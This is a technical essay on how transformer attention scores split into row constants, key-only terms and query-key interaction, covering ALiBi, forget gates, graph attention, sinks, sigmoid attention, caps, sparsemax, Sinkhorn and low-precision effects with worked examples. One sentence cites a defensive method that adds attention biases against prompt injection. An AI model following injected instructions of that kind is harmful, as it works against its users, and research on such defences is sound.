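Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They studied heads that put weight on the token a fixed distance back, a pattern that appears on a heatmap as a bright line parallel to the diagonal. They searched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B with 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, and selected heads whose average weight at one distance between 0 and 4 tokens was at least 0.1. On prompts made of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of that average weight, so the pattern depends little on what the text is about.

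In these heads the queries or the keys, before the rotation, point in nearly the same direction for every token. If both were exactly the same for all tokens, the score would depend only on distance, as a sum of cosines:

S_ij = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l(i − j) + φ_l),

where θ_l is the speed of pair l and the sizes A_l and phases φ_l are the same for all tokens. The line appears at the distance where the cosines reinforce one another.

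Cheng and colleagues traced the near-identical vectors to the first layer. In Qwen2.5, they found that the cause was very large query or key biases, which outweigh the part that varies by token. Llama3 and Gemma have no such biases, but their token vectors share a common direction, which the query and key matrices pass on to the queries and keys. This is the constant component u from above, and it acts like a bias. So a model can show the effect even if its parameter list has no key bias.

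These heads make the heatmap hard to interpret. Their scores depend on the pair (i, j), so they count as interaction under the definition used here, but much of the pattern remains when the tokens are replaced with random ones. A term that depends on both query and key may depend only on the distance between their positions.

### A distance penalty that is a key-only term

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) handles word order without position vectors. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) subtract a penalty of m(i − j) from each score, where i − j is the distance between the query and the key. They fix the slope m for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. They present this as a relative position method that favors recent tokens.

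The penalty mentions both i and j, so it looks like a term of the pairwise kind. But

−m(i − j) = −mi + mj,

and −mi is a row constant. What remains is mj, a bonus that grows with the position of the key and is the same for every query. Take m = 1/2 and the query at position 3. The penalties for the three keys are −1, −0.5 and 0, and the bonuses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The two rows differ by 1.5 throughout, so they give the same weights.

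A term that doesn't depend on the query's position can still produce a preference for nearby tokens because of the causal mask. The term gives later keys more weight for every query, and the mask makes the latest available keys the ones just before the query. With m = 1/2, each step to the right multiplies a key's weight relative to its neighbour by about 1.65. With m = 1/256, the factor is 1.004 per step, which still compounds to about 50 over 1,000 tokens.

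Programmers have used this shortcut for years. FlashAttention is a widely used program for computing attention quickly. When the mask is causal, the copy of its code on Hugging Face adds the slope times the column index, with the comment "we add the same bias vector to all rows". Hugging Face also hosts a copy of the code for BLOOM, an open language model that uses ALiBi, which has a comment that the method "relies on a translation invariance of softmax for quick implementation".

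The shortcut fails without a causal mask. In *Modifying ALiBi for Encoder-Attention or Cross-Attention*, Press (ofirpress on GitHub) warned that the quick bias matrix is correct only on and below the diagonal, so it doesn't work for models such as BERT, where tokens attend in both directions. The full penalty, −m|i − j|, raises key 1's score relative to key 2's by m for query 1 and lowers it by m for query 2, which a single bonus per key can't do. FlashAttention therefore has a second branch for this case, in which the bias depends on both the row and the column. The same formula can thus be a key-only term with a causal mask and an interaction between tokens without one.

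Under a causal mask, a position term f(i − j) splits into a query part and a key part only if f is a straight line. If it splits, moving from key j to key j + 1 must change it by the same amount for every query, so f must change by the same amount at every distance. The cosines of rotary encoding don't meet this condition. The position term of T5, an earlier Google model, generally doesn't either. As Press and colleagues describe it, T5 learns a separate number for each short distance and a shared number for each group of longer distances.

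GPT-2 has learned position vectors and a query bias, which together produce an effect similar to ALiBi's. The query bias adds the key-only term b_q·W_k x_j to the scores, and part of x_j is the position vector. The notes *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* compute the positional part of this term for the first layer. Once the causal mask is taken into account, it tends to be larger for nearby keys than for distant ones, which the notes link to the idea that early layers join neighbouring tokens into words. A band of heavy weights near the diagonal can therefore come from a term that does not depend on the query. In most heads of that layer, the part of the term that comes from the token itself increases with the length of the token's vector.

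### Forget gates

In ALiBi the bonus depends only on position. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, let it depend on the text. For each token t, a head computes a forget gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the token's vector. Before normalisation, it multiplies the contribution of key j to query i by all the gates after j up to and including i. A low gate at one token therefore reduces the influence of everything before it. In terms of scores, the head adds

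D_ij = log f_(j+1) + … + log f_i.

The sum D_ij, which runs over the tokens between key j and query i, looks pairwise but splits into a query-only term and a key-only term. Let c_i be the sum of the log gates from the first token up to i. Then D_ij = c_i − c_j. The term c_i is constant across the row, so it cancels in the softmax and only the key-only term −c_j remains.

With three tokens and gates of f_2 = 0.5 and f_3 = 0.8, the gates multiply query 3's unnormalised weights on the three keys by 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and query 2's weights on the first two keys by 0.5 and 1. No product includes f_1, so we can set it to 1. The key-only factors exp(−c_j) are then 1, 2 and 2.5. The multipliers for query 3 are 0.4 times these factors, and those for query 2 are 0.5 times the first two. Normalisation cancels the constants 0.4 and 0.5, so the gates and the key-only factors give the same attention weights.

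To save memory, Lin and colleagues' program stores the list of c values and computes c_i − c_j when needed, without building the full table. *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (2025) also writes the table as a matrix with constant rows minus a matrix with constant columns. Both keep the query term c_i, although it has no effect on the weights. Keeping it does make the values easier to handle numerically, since c_i − c_j is zero at the query's own position, whereas −c_j alone grows with the length of the text.

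If every gate equals exp(−m), then −c_j = mj, which gives ALiBi. If the gates vary, −c_j depends on token j and every token before it, so "key-only" here means that the value is the same for every query, even though it depends on more than one token.

In models with 760 million parameters trained on about 48 billion tokens, the Forgetting Transformer predicted long texts better than a standard transformer with rotary encoding. Gates that depend on the text also did better than ALiBi's fixed slopes. Some heads learned strong forgetting and attended locally, while others had gates close to 1 and spread their attention over the whole text. Key-only terms made the difference in these comparisons, so they are more than background.

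### Graph attention and rankings that ignore the query

A graph attention network (GAT) applies attention to the nodes of a graph, for example the atoms of a molecule. Each node attends to its neighbours, with its own vector h_i as the query. The score doesn't use a dot product between query and key. The network places the two transformed vectors end to end, multiplies them by a learned vector a and applies a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones by a fixed factor. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split a into a half for the query and a half for the key, which gives

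e_ij = LeakyReLU(a_1·W h_i + a_2·W h_j).

The brackets contain just a query-only term and a key-only term. Without the LeakyReLU, the query term would cancel and all nodes with the same neighbours would have identical weights.

With LeakyReLU, we can't cancel the query term, because it isn't simply added to the final score. It affects whether the sum of the query and key terms is negative, and so whether LeakyReLU shrinks it. Suppose the key terms are 2, 1 and 0, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. A query term of 0 gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A query term of −3 gives sums of −1, −2 and −3, which shrink to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 and give weights of 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. The second set of weights is more even, but the keys rank in the same order. This is true for any query term, because LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order.

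Brody and colleagues call this static attention, in which the same key has the highest score for every query. They contrast it with dynamic attention, in which the parameters can be set to give each query's assigned key the highest score, for any assignment of keys to queries. The query in a GAT can change only the sharpness of the weights. Using several heads doesn't remove the limit, because each head has its own fixed ranking.

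They built a small task to show the effect of this limitation. Half of the nodes have a letter and a number, and the other half have only a letter. Each node of the second kind must find the number that goes with its letter, so every query needs a different key. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training examples, at any problem size and however long they trained it. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs.

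The repair changes the order of operations. In a GAT, W and a act one after the other with nothing in between, so they amount to a single linear step. GATv2 applies the LeakyReLU between them:

e_ij = a·LeakyReLU(W[h_i ‖ h_j]),

where ‖ means placing one vector after the other. The function now acts on each entry of a vector separately, and the weighted sum of the results doesn't in general split into a query part and a key part. If each node has a single number h, for instance, W can produce the two entries h_i − h_j and h_j − h_i. With the factor of 0.2, LeakyReLU turns these into two numbers that add up to 0.8|h_i − h_j|, and a negative a makes the score highest for the key most similar to the query. This has the same shape as ALiBi's penalty without a mask, and it is interaction for the same reason.

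With one head, GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on the lookup task in both training and testing, even with 100 different keys. It also outperformed GAT on 12 benchmarks, including one on predicting 13 properties of molecules, where it improved on a carefully tuned GAT by 11.5%. Brody and colleagues used the same matrix for query and key in GATv2 in these experiments, so the gain can't come from extra parameters.

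## Checking that the model's normalisation has this invariance

The cancellations described so far depend on the plain softmax, whose denominator is only a sum over the keys. Many recent models compute their weights slightly differently, and in some a row constant changes the result. This can be tested by adding a number c to every score in a row and checking whether c drops out of the model's formula. Adding a number to every score in a column similarly tests whether key-only terms matter.

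### A learned sink in the denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, objected that the softmax forces every head to add something to the output, even where it has no useful information. He proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / (1 + Σ_l exp(S_il)).

The 1 acts like an extra key with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros. If all the scores in a row fall far below zero, all its weights go to zero, whereas with the plain softmax they would still sum to one. Miller ran no experiments, but Su and colleagues report that the change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

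Later models replace the 1 with exp(s), where s is a number that each head learns in training and then uses for every query and every text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in the company's two open-weight models. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the design to Miller's constant.

Write Z_i again for the sum of the exponentials of row i. Adding c to the row gives

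A′_ij = exp(c)·exp(S_ij) / (exp(s) + exp(c)·Z_i).

The factor exp(c) no longer cancels, because the sink term doesn't contain it. Query 2 from the running example has scores of 2, −1 and −1. With s = 0, its weights are 0.810, 0.040 and 0.040, which add up to 0.890. Subtracting 3 from all three scores lowers the weights to 0.262, 0.013 and 0.013, which add up to 0.288. In both cases, key 1 has about 20 times the weight of each of the other two keys. As Miller pointed out, the extra term doesn't change the ratios between the real keys' weights.

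*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the weight with a sink equals the plain softmax weight multiplied by σ(log Z_i − s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax weight unchanged but changes the sigmoid factor. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) makes the same comparison for Miller's version, where lowering all the scores in a row together reduces the total weight on real tokens, which cannot happen with the plain softmax.

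Several terms that cancel in a plain softmax therefore matter in a model with a sink. A key bias changes the total weight even if the model doesn't rotate its keys. ALiBi's penalty −m(i − j) contains the row constant −mi, so a program that keeps only the bonus mj gives later queries too much total weight. Dropping the query term in the Forgetting Transformer has the same effect. The gradient check also changes, because a row's score derivatives sum to zero only if the sum includes that row's derivative with respect to s.

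*Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned biases to the attention scores of gpt-oss, with the aim of making models more robust to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Adding the same bias to every token score but not to the sink would move weight between the text and the sink. The method therefore also gives the sink a bias with the same starting value, so the modified model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training can then make the two biases differ.

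### What the sink makes measurable

Miller knew the softmax from economics, where it describes how people choose between products. Each product has a utility, a number for how attractive it is, and its market share is the softmax of the utilities. Adding 5 to the utility of every car leaves the shares unchanged, so economists can't tell from car sales alone how much people want a car at all. They can measure this if they also count the people who buy no car and fix the utility of that outside option at zero. If 80% of people buy no car and 10% buy a particular car, that car's utility is log(0.10/0.80), or about −2.1.

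The sink is an outside option for the query. Let T_i be the total weight of row i on real tokens, so that 1 − T_i is the sink's share. Then

S_ij = s + log(A_ij / (1 − T_i)).

Anyone who can read s from the model's parameters can recover every score from the weights, including its row constant. For query 2 and key 1, the weights above give log(0.810/0.110) = 2.0, the original score. If s is unknown, the weights determine the scores up to one constant for the whole head, because adding the same number to s and to every score doesn't change the weights. Scores from different rows can still be compared, unlike with a plain softmax.

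The recovery requires precise weights. Query 3 has high scores, so the sink's share is only 0.00045, and the total would round to 1 in a map with three decimal places.

A head with a plain softmax can use the first token for a similar purpose. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the token's attention weight acts as a gate on the rest of the row. The gate is again a sigmoid, with the first token's score in place of s. But that score depends on the query and includes the row constant, like every other score in the row. Like an outside option whose utility differs from person to person, it doesn't give the rows a common zero level.

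The newly measurable level shows how strongly a query attends to the text as a whole but contains no information about which key it favours. Subtracting the row mean from the log weights still removes the level and gives the same row-centred scores as before. A study of how a query ranks its keys can therefore ignore the level, but measuring how much the head contributes to the output requires it.

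### Output gates

Many models from 2026 use another way to let a head contribute little to the output. After the softmax, they multiply the head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the vector at the query position. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training with such a gate reduced the average weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. The softmax is unchanged, so row constants still cancel. However, a heatmap of the weights does not show the gate, and a row whose weights sum to one may contribute almost nothing to the output.

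### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention has no sum over the row at all. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, a paper from 2024, computes each weight from its own score as

A_ij = σ(S_ij + b),

and recommends b = −log n for a text of n tokens. Row constants and key-only terms both change the weights. With b known, S_ij = log(A_ij/(1 − A_ij)) − b, so the weights determine every score. The two cells of the running example with a score of 5.5 have very different softmax weights, but with n = 3 sigmoid attention gives both a weight of 0.988. Knowing the score of a cell still doesn't settle how much of it comes from the query, the key or the pair.

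### Capped scores

*Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open models from Google, describes a cap on the scores before the softmax:

S_ij → 50·tanh(S_ij/50).

Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out on both sides, which keeps every capped score between −50 and 50. A constant added to a row after the cap cancels in the softmax, but one added before the cap pushes the scores onto a flatter part of the curve and shrinks the gaps between them. For query 2, the cap barely changes the original scores, and key 1 has a weight of 0.909. Adding 40 to the row before the cap shrinks the gap between key 1 and the other keys from 3.0 to about 1.66 after the cap, and key 1's weight falls to 0.724.

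The attention weights of such a model determine differences between the capped scores, but not between the original scores. A gap of 1.66 between capped scores could come from an original gap of 1.66 near zero or 3 near 40. Recording and centring the capped scores avoids this problem.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing Gemma 2's attention cap with query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key before the dot product. The softmax then has its usual invariance, but a bias added to the keys before the rescaling doesn't cancel, because the rescaling factor differs from key to key. For Gemma 4, MaxText, a library for training language models, switches on query-key normalisation and reads the attention cap from a configuration file, so whether there is a cap depends on that file. Gemma 2 also caps its next-token scores, at 30, so a model description that lists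 only a final cap doesn't show whether the attention scores are capped.

Some models clip scores at ±50 instead of compressing them smoothly. Row constants then cancel as long as every score stays within the limits, but scores of 55 and 60 both become 50, so the difference between them is lost. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found that hardly any scores reached the limit on texts of 1,024 tokens.

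### Sparsemax and top-k selection

Sparsemax is a replacement for the softmax that can give a key a weight of exactly zero:

A_ij = max(0, S_ij − τ_i),

where the threshold τ_i takes whatever value makes the row sum to one. Adding c to the row raises the threshold by c as well, so the weights stay the same. With scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The difference between the two positive weights equals the difference between their scores. The third key's score could be anything up to 0.3. In the running example, key 1 leads by at least 2 in every row, so sparsemax gives it all the weight for all three queries. The map then contains no trace of the differences between the queries.

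Top-k selection keeps the k keys with the highest scores and applies the softmax to those scores. Adding the same constant to every score in the row changes neither the order of the keys nor the weights of the selected ones.

Recent models usually select keys using a separate score that takes less compute, so a zero weight is harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that first compress each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. A small indexer with its own queries and keys ranks these entries, and the head then computes its own scores for the top-ranked entries and a window of recent tokens. Some columns of the attention map therefore correspond to groups of tokens. An excluded entry ranked low in the indexer, but the head might have scored it higher than some of the selected entries. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers reuse the 512 entries that an earlier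 layer selected, so the selection doesn't depend on the current layer's queries.

DeepSeek-V4 combines its selection with a learned sink. The selection would preserve the invariance, but the sink removes it.

### Sinkhorn normalisation

The Sinkhorn algorithm takes the exponentials of the scores and rescales rows and columns in turn until both have the required sums. Rosario Freytes includes it in *Geometric Attention* as an alternative to normalising each row. If every row and column must sum to one, the result has the form

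A_ij = u_i·exp(S_ij)·v_j,

with one positive factor u_i per row and one factor v_j per column. Adding a_i to row i and b_j to column j multiplies each exponential by exp(a_i)·exp(b_j). Dividing u_i by exp(a_i) and v_j by exp(b_j) gives back the old table. For positive exponentials, only one table of this form has the required sums, so the weights can't have changed. Row constants and key-only terms both cancel, and only the interaction affects the weights.

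In the running example, the Sinkhorn weights are:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.494 | 0.324 | 0.182 |
| Query 2 | 0.324 | 0.351 | 0.324 |
| Query 3 | 0.182 | 0.324 | 0.494 |

The dark first column of the softmax map has disappeared. Query 3 now has its largest weight on key 3, the cell that a search for heavy edges would have missed. The product of the two corner weights of 0.494 divided by the product of the two corner weights of 0.182 is about 7.4. The softmax weights give the same ratio for these four cells because the row and column factors cancel.

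With a causal mask, Sinkhorn attention whose rows and columns all have the same sum passes no information between tokens. The first query can attend only to key 1, so it takes all the weight that key 1 can receive. The second query must then put all its weight on key 2, and likewise each later query can attend only to its own key.

DeepSeek-V4 applies the Sinkhorn algorithm to a small table that mixes parallel copies of the vector at each position, not to attention weights. It runs 20 rounds, normalising columns first and then rows. With this order, a column constant cancels exactly in the first step, while the effect of a row constant shrinks with each round and disappears only in the limit.

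### Which models use which normalisation

| Normalisation | Row constant | Key-only term | What the weights leave open | Open-weight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | cancels | matters | level of each row | Gemma 3 |
| Softmax with output gate | cancels | matters | level of each row | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent Hy4 |
| Softmax with sink or added 1 | changes the total weight | matters | nothing if s is known, otherwise one constant per head | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, InfiX-V1 |
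| Sigmoid | matters | matters | nothing if b is known | |
| Tanh cap, then softmax | cancels only after the cap | matters | original score differences | Gemma 2 |
| Sparsemax | cancels | matters | level of each row, exact scores of excluded keys | |
| Top-k, then plain softmax | cancels | matters | level of each row, scores of excluded keys | GLM-5.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Sinkhorn | cancels | cancels | row levels and key-only terms | |

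In the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, about half of the entries from late August to late November 2026 have output gates, and many select keys with an indexer. Mistral's trillion-parameter model and Kimi K3.1 Pro both use an indexer and keep up to 2,048 tokens per query. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, 69 of the 93 attention layers use a form of linear attention, which has no softmax, so the results for softmax weights don't apply to those layers.

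Only one of these entries, the one for a coding model from the company Recursive, mentions learned sinks, but the short descriptions may leave them out. The entries for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 models don't mention sinks, although Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the full formula for the sinks in their predecessor. It is therefore safer to check a model's code than to rely on a summary of its architecture.

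Xiaomi also tested the sink in a model with 32 billion parameters, where most attention layers could attend to only 128 tokens. The model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without sinks and 58.3 with them. A version in which every layer could attend to the whole text scored 57.3. The sink made no difference on a set of school mathematics problems. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that replacing full attention with windows in three of every four layers made the model worse even with the sink. Adding more key and value heads brought its performance close to the original's.

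### Large row constants in low precision

A row constant that cancels in theory can still distort the weights through rounding. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart.

Adding a row constant of 256 to query 1's scores gives 261.5, 258 and 257.5. Bfloat16 rounds these to 262, 258 and 258, so keys 2 and 3 get the same score. Adding 256 to query 3's scores gives 263.5, 261 and 261.5, which round to 264, 260 and 262. The scores for keys 2 and 3 now differ by 2 instead of 0.5, and the weight on key 2 drops from 0.067 to 0.016.

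Subtracting the row maximum can't restore differences that rounding has already removed, so a program has to keep enough digits when it computes the scores. MaxText has separate settings for using 32-bit numbers in the query-key products and in the scores. Near 256, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are only about 0.00003 apart.

With a learned sink s, a program must subtract the same number from s as from the scores. Xiaomi subtracts the larger of the row maximum and s from every score and from s. Subtracting only from the scores would change the total weight on the text.

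SageAttention, a program for fast attention, uses the invariance to reduce rounding errors. It stores queries and keys as 8-bit integers, which have only about 250 levels. Suppose the same entry in three keys is 100.2, 100.1 and 100.0. If 127 levels cover the range from 0 to 100.2, the step is about 0.8, and all three values round to the same integer. SageAttention first subtracts the mean key k̄ from every key, so the entries become 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the step shrinks to about 0.0008. This lowers every score in row i by q_i·k̄/√d, which doesn't change the weights in plain softmax. In a head with a learned sink s, the program would also have to subtract q_i·k̄/√d from s, separately for each query. In sigmoid attention, it would have to add q_i·k̄/√d back to every score.

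### Adding new tokens to centred keys

When generating text, a language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and some methods save memory by replacing part of this cache with a summary. He and Yu (2026), in *Append-Observational Geometry and Nonlinear Widths of Softmax Attention States*, show that row constants matter when new tokens are appended after such a summary. For each query, the summary must supply D, the sum of the exponentials of the scores, and N, the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. The head's output is N/D. A new token adds its exponential to D and its weighted value to N.

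Subtracting the mean key from the cached keys multiplies N and D by the same factor, exp(−q_i·k̄/√d), so the output for the existing text stays the same. But if new tokens keep their original keys, their contributions to N and D are on a different scale from those of the cached tokens.

The scores of query 3 have a mean of 6. Their exponentials add up to about 2,201 before centring and 5.46 after it. Suppose a fourth token is added with a score of 6, whose exponential is about 403. Its correct weight is 403/(2,201 + 403), or 0.155. Combining its uncentred score with the centred summary of the earlier tokens gives it a weight of 403/(5.46 + 403), or 0.987, which leaves the earlier tokens a combined weight of only 0.013.

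He and Yu prove that if D is wrong by a factor of exp(δ), the share of the earlier text can be wrong by up to tanh(δ/4). With δ = 6, as in the example, this limit is 0.905. A program can avoid the error by subtracting the same mean key from every new key, or by multiplying N and D by exp(q_i·k̄/√d) before it adds the new tokens.

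## Separating key-only terms from interaction by centring

Row centring removes the part of the scores that has no effect on a plain softmax, but the remaining scores still combine a preference shared across queries with differences between queries. In the running example, the row-centred scores of key 1 are 2.5, 2 and 1.5. They are all high because key 1 scores well above the row mean for every query, and they differ because the margin is larger for some queries than for others. Subtracting column means as well as row means separates the shared preference from these differences.

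### The four parts of a score

Write r_i for the mean of row i, c_j for the mean of column j and g for the mean of the whole table. Every score is then a sum of four parts:

S_ij = g + (r_i − g) + (c_j − g) + C_ij.

The interaction C_ij is whatever the first three parts leave over:

C_ij = S_ij − r_i − c_j + g.

Statisticians call this calculation double centring. The grand mean g has a plus sign because subtracting both the row mean and the column mean removes it twice. In the example, the row means are 3, 0 and 6, the column means are 5, 2 and 2, and the grand mean is 3.

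| Part | Formula | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | g | 3 |
| Row term | r_i − g | 0, −3, 3 (queries 1 to 3) |
| Key-only term | b_j = c_j − g | 2, −1, −1 (keys 1 to 3) |
| Interaction | C_ij | query 1: 0.5, 0, −0.5; query 2: 0, 0, 0; query 3: −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

For query 3 and key 3, the parts are 3 + 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, the original score.

Only two of the nine cells have a positive interaction: query 1 with key 1, and query 3 with key 3. Both interactions are 0.5, but the attention weights in the heatmap are 0.954 for the first and 0.111 for the second. Query 3 and key 1 have the highest raw score in the table, 7.5, but their interaction is negative.

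Rosario Freytes proves that C is the only table that differs from S by row constants and key-only terms and also sums to zero along every row and column. The difference between any two such tables has the form a_i + b_j and also sums to zero along every row and column. All the a_i must be equal because the row sums are zero, and all the b_j must be equal because the column sums are zero. The difference is therefore the same number in every cell, and that number must be zero for the sums to be zero.

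Because the parts sum to zero in this way, their squares add up without cross terms. Of the total squared deviation of 73, the row term contributes 54, the key-only term 18 and the interaction 1. The row term can't be recovered from the weights, so the interaction makes up 1/19, or about 5%, of the part that can be recovered.

The number of independent quantities splits differently. Without a mask, the weights determine n(n − 1) independent numbers. The key-only term accounts for n − 1 of them, since its values sum to zero, and the interaction accounts for the other (n − 1)². In the example, the key-only term has two and the interaction has four. With 256 tokens, the counts are 255 and 65,025, so the key-only term can dominate a table even though nearly all the independent numbers belong to the interaction.

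### Matrix form, and the calculation from weights

For n tokens, the centring matrix is P = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. With three tokens, P has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. Multiplying S by P on the right subtracts each row's mean, and multiplying by P on the left subtracts each column's mean. Doing both gives

C = P S P.

If the table has different numbers of queries and keys, the left and right matrices have different sizes, but nothing else changes. P turns a column of ones into zeros, so multiplying by P on the right removes any constant added to a row, and multiplying on the left removes any constant added to a column.

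We don't need the scores to calculate C. The log weights differ from the scores only by the row constants log Z_i, so P removes the difference, and Sui and colleagues conclude that

C = P (log A) P.

The earlier table of row-centred log weights contains the result of the right-hand multiplication, where Lee stops. Its column means, 2, −1 and −1, are the key-only term. Subtracting them from the rows (2.5, −1, −1.5), (2, −1, −1) and (1.5, −1, −0.5) leaves the interaction. Someone with only the heatmap can therefore recover both parts. Even weights rounded to two decimal places give an interaction of about 0.48 for query 1 and key 1 and 0.45 for query 3 and key 3, compared with the exact value of 0.5 for both.

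The formula doesn't cover a full causal mask, and the values depend on which queries and keys go into the means.

### Base weights

Row constants are a gauge. Key-only terms are not, because changing them alters the weights, but they aren't interaction either, since they favour a key for every query alike. Leaving the row terms out of the softmax makes the roles of the two visible parts clear:

A_ij = w_j·exp(C_ij) / Σ_l w_l·exp(C_il), with w_j = exp(b_j).

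The numbers w_j are the base weights, which are the same for every query. Multiplying each w_j by exp(C_ij) and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the attention weights for query i. In the example, the base weights are exp(2), exp(−1) and exp(−1), or 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045 after dividing by their sum.

| | Interaction | Base weight × exp(C_ij) | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.499, 0.045, 0.027 | 0.954, 0.029, 0.017 |
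| Query 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 |
| Query 3 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.552, 0.045, 0.075 | 0.821, 0.067, 0.111 |

Query 2 has no interaction with any key, so its weights are the base weights. Query 3 gives key 1 a weight of 0.821 despite their negative interaction, because key 1's base weight is so high. Without the key-only term, query 3's weights would be 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and key 3 would have the largest weight.

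Comparing a weight with its base weight doesn't give the interaction directly, because the rescaling affects the whole row. Query 3 and key 2 have zero interaction, yet their weight is 0.067 and their base weight is 0.045. Query 3's factor lowers the large contribution of key 1, which leaves more of the total for the other keys. Ratios of weights within the row avoid this problem. Keys 2 and 3 have the same base weight, but in row 3 the weight of key 3 is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times that of key 2.

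The size of an interaction is also a poor guide to how much it changes the attention weights. In row 1, an interaction of 0.5 raises the weight on key 1 from 0.909 to 0.954, a gain of 5%. In row 3, an interaction of the same value helps raise the weight on key 3 from 0.045 to 0.111, more than doubling it.

The difference between a gauge and a key-only term matters in software. *SageBwd* (2026) describes a method for training with low-precision attention that can subtract the mean key from all keys before rounding, as SageAttention does. The gradient for query i sums the keys, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to its score. These derivatives sum to zero in every row, so subtracting the mean key leaves the gradient unchanged and requires no correction.

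Subtracting the mean query is more complicated. The gradient for key j is the sum of the queries, each multiplied by its score derivative in column j, and these derivatives need not sum to zero. Their sum is the derivative of the loss with respect to the key-only term b_j, which affects the attention weights. The program therefore has to add this sum times the mean query back to the gradient. In *SageBwd*'s experiments, subtracting the mean key was necessary for stable training, while subtracting the mean query slightly worsened the gradients in some cases.

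### The same split from queries and keys

Yin and colleagues reached this decomposition from the vectors instead of the score table. Let μ_q be the mean query and μ_k the mean key. Writing each query as its mean plus a deviation, doing the same for each key and multiplying out gives

q_i·k_j = (q_i − μ_q)·(k_j − μ_k) + μ_q·k_j + q_i·μ_k − μ_q·μ_k.

The third and fourth terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. (Yin and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign. Multiplying out gives a minus, but the term cancels either way.) Yin and colleagues call the first term the whitened pairwise term and the second the unary term. In statistics, whitening usually also rescales the data to equal variance, but here it only means subtracting the means.

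After division by √d, these four terms match the parts of the score table. The dot product is linear, so the average of q_i·k_j over all queries is μ_q·k_j. The second term is therefore the column mean c_j. Similarly, the third is the row mean r_i, and μ_q·μ_k is the grand mean g. The first term must then be C_ij. The column means of 5, 2 and 2 exceed the key-only term of 2, −1 and −1 by the grand mean of 3, and adding 3 to every score doesn't change the attention weights.

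It follows that the base weights are the attention weights a query would have if it were equal to the mean query. In the running example, query 2 has these weights without being the mean query. The following vectors produce the example's scores, with the division by √d already included in the queries:

| | Query | Query minus mean | Key | Key minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) |
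| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−3, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 1, −1) | (3, 0, −1) | (1, −1, −0.5) | (0, −1, −0.5) |

The mean query is (3, 1, 0) and the mean key is (1, 0, 0). The interaction between a query and a key depends on the dot product of their deviations from these means. Query 2 is three units from the mean query, but its interaction with every key is zero, because it differs from the mean only in the first entry and all the keys have the same first entry. A query can therefore be far from the mean and still attend in the same way as the mean query, so this distance is a poor measure of interaction.

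Centring also captures key-only terms that a reader might miss in the formula. If a head computes q_i = W_q x_i + b_q, its mean query is W_q x̄ + b_q, where x̄ is the mean token vector. The key-only term (W_q x̄ + b_q)·k_j/√d therefore includes the effects of both the query bias and any component that the token vectors share.

With rotary position encoding, the derivation works if we rotate each query and key by its own position before taking the means. If the model adds a position term to the dot product, as T5 does, the query-key split leaves out that term, so it is simpler to centre the complete score table.

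*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used this split to find out what certain heads respond to in Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model. On multiple-choice questions, these heads pick out the letter of the correct answer. The paper averaged each of the four terms over 1,024 prompts, 256 for each correct letter. In every one of the heads, only the product of centred queries and centred keys seemed to identify the correct letter. This is evidence against the keys alone encoding correctness, which would make any query favour the right letter.

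That result shows that the keys alone cannot explain those heads, but other models can work differently. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favour correct answers in every context, and part of that preference would appear in the key-only term. A key-only term can therefore carry information relevant to the task.

### Why subtract the means?

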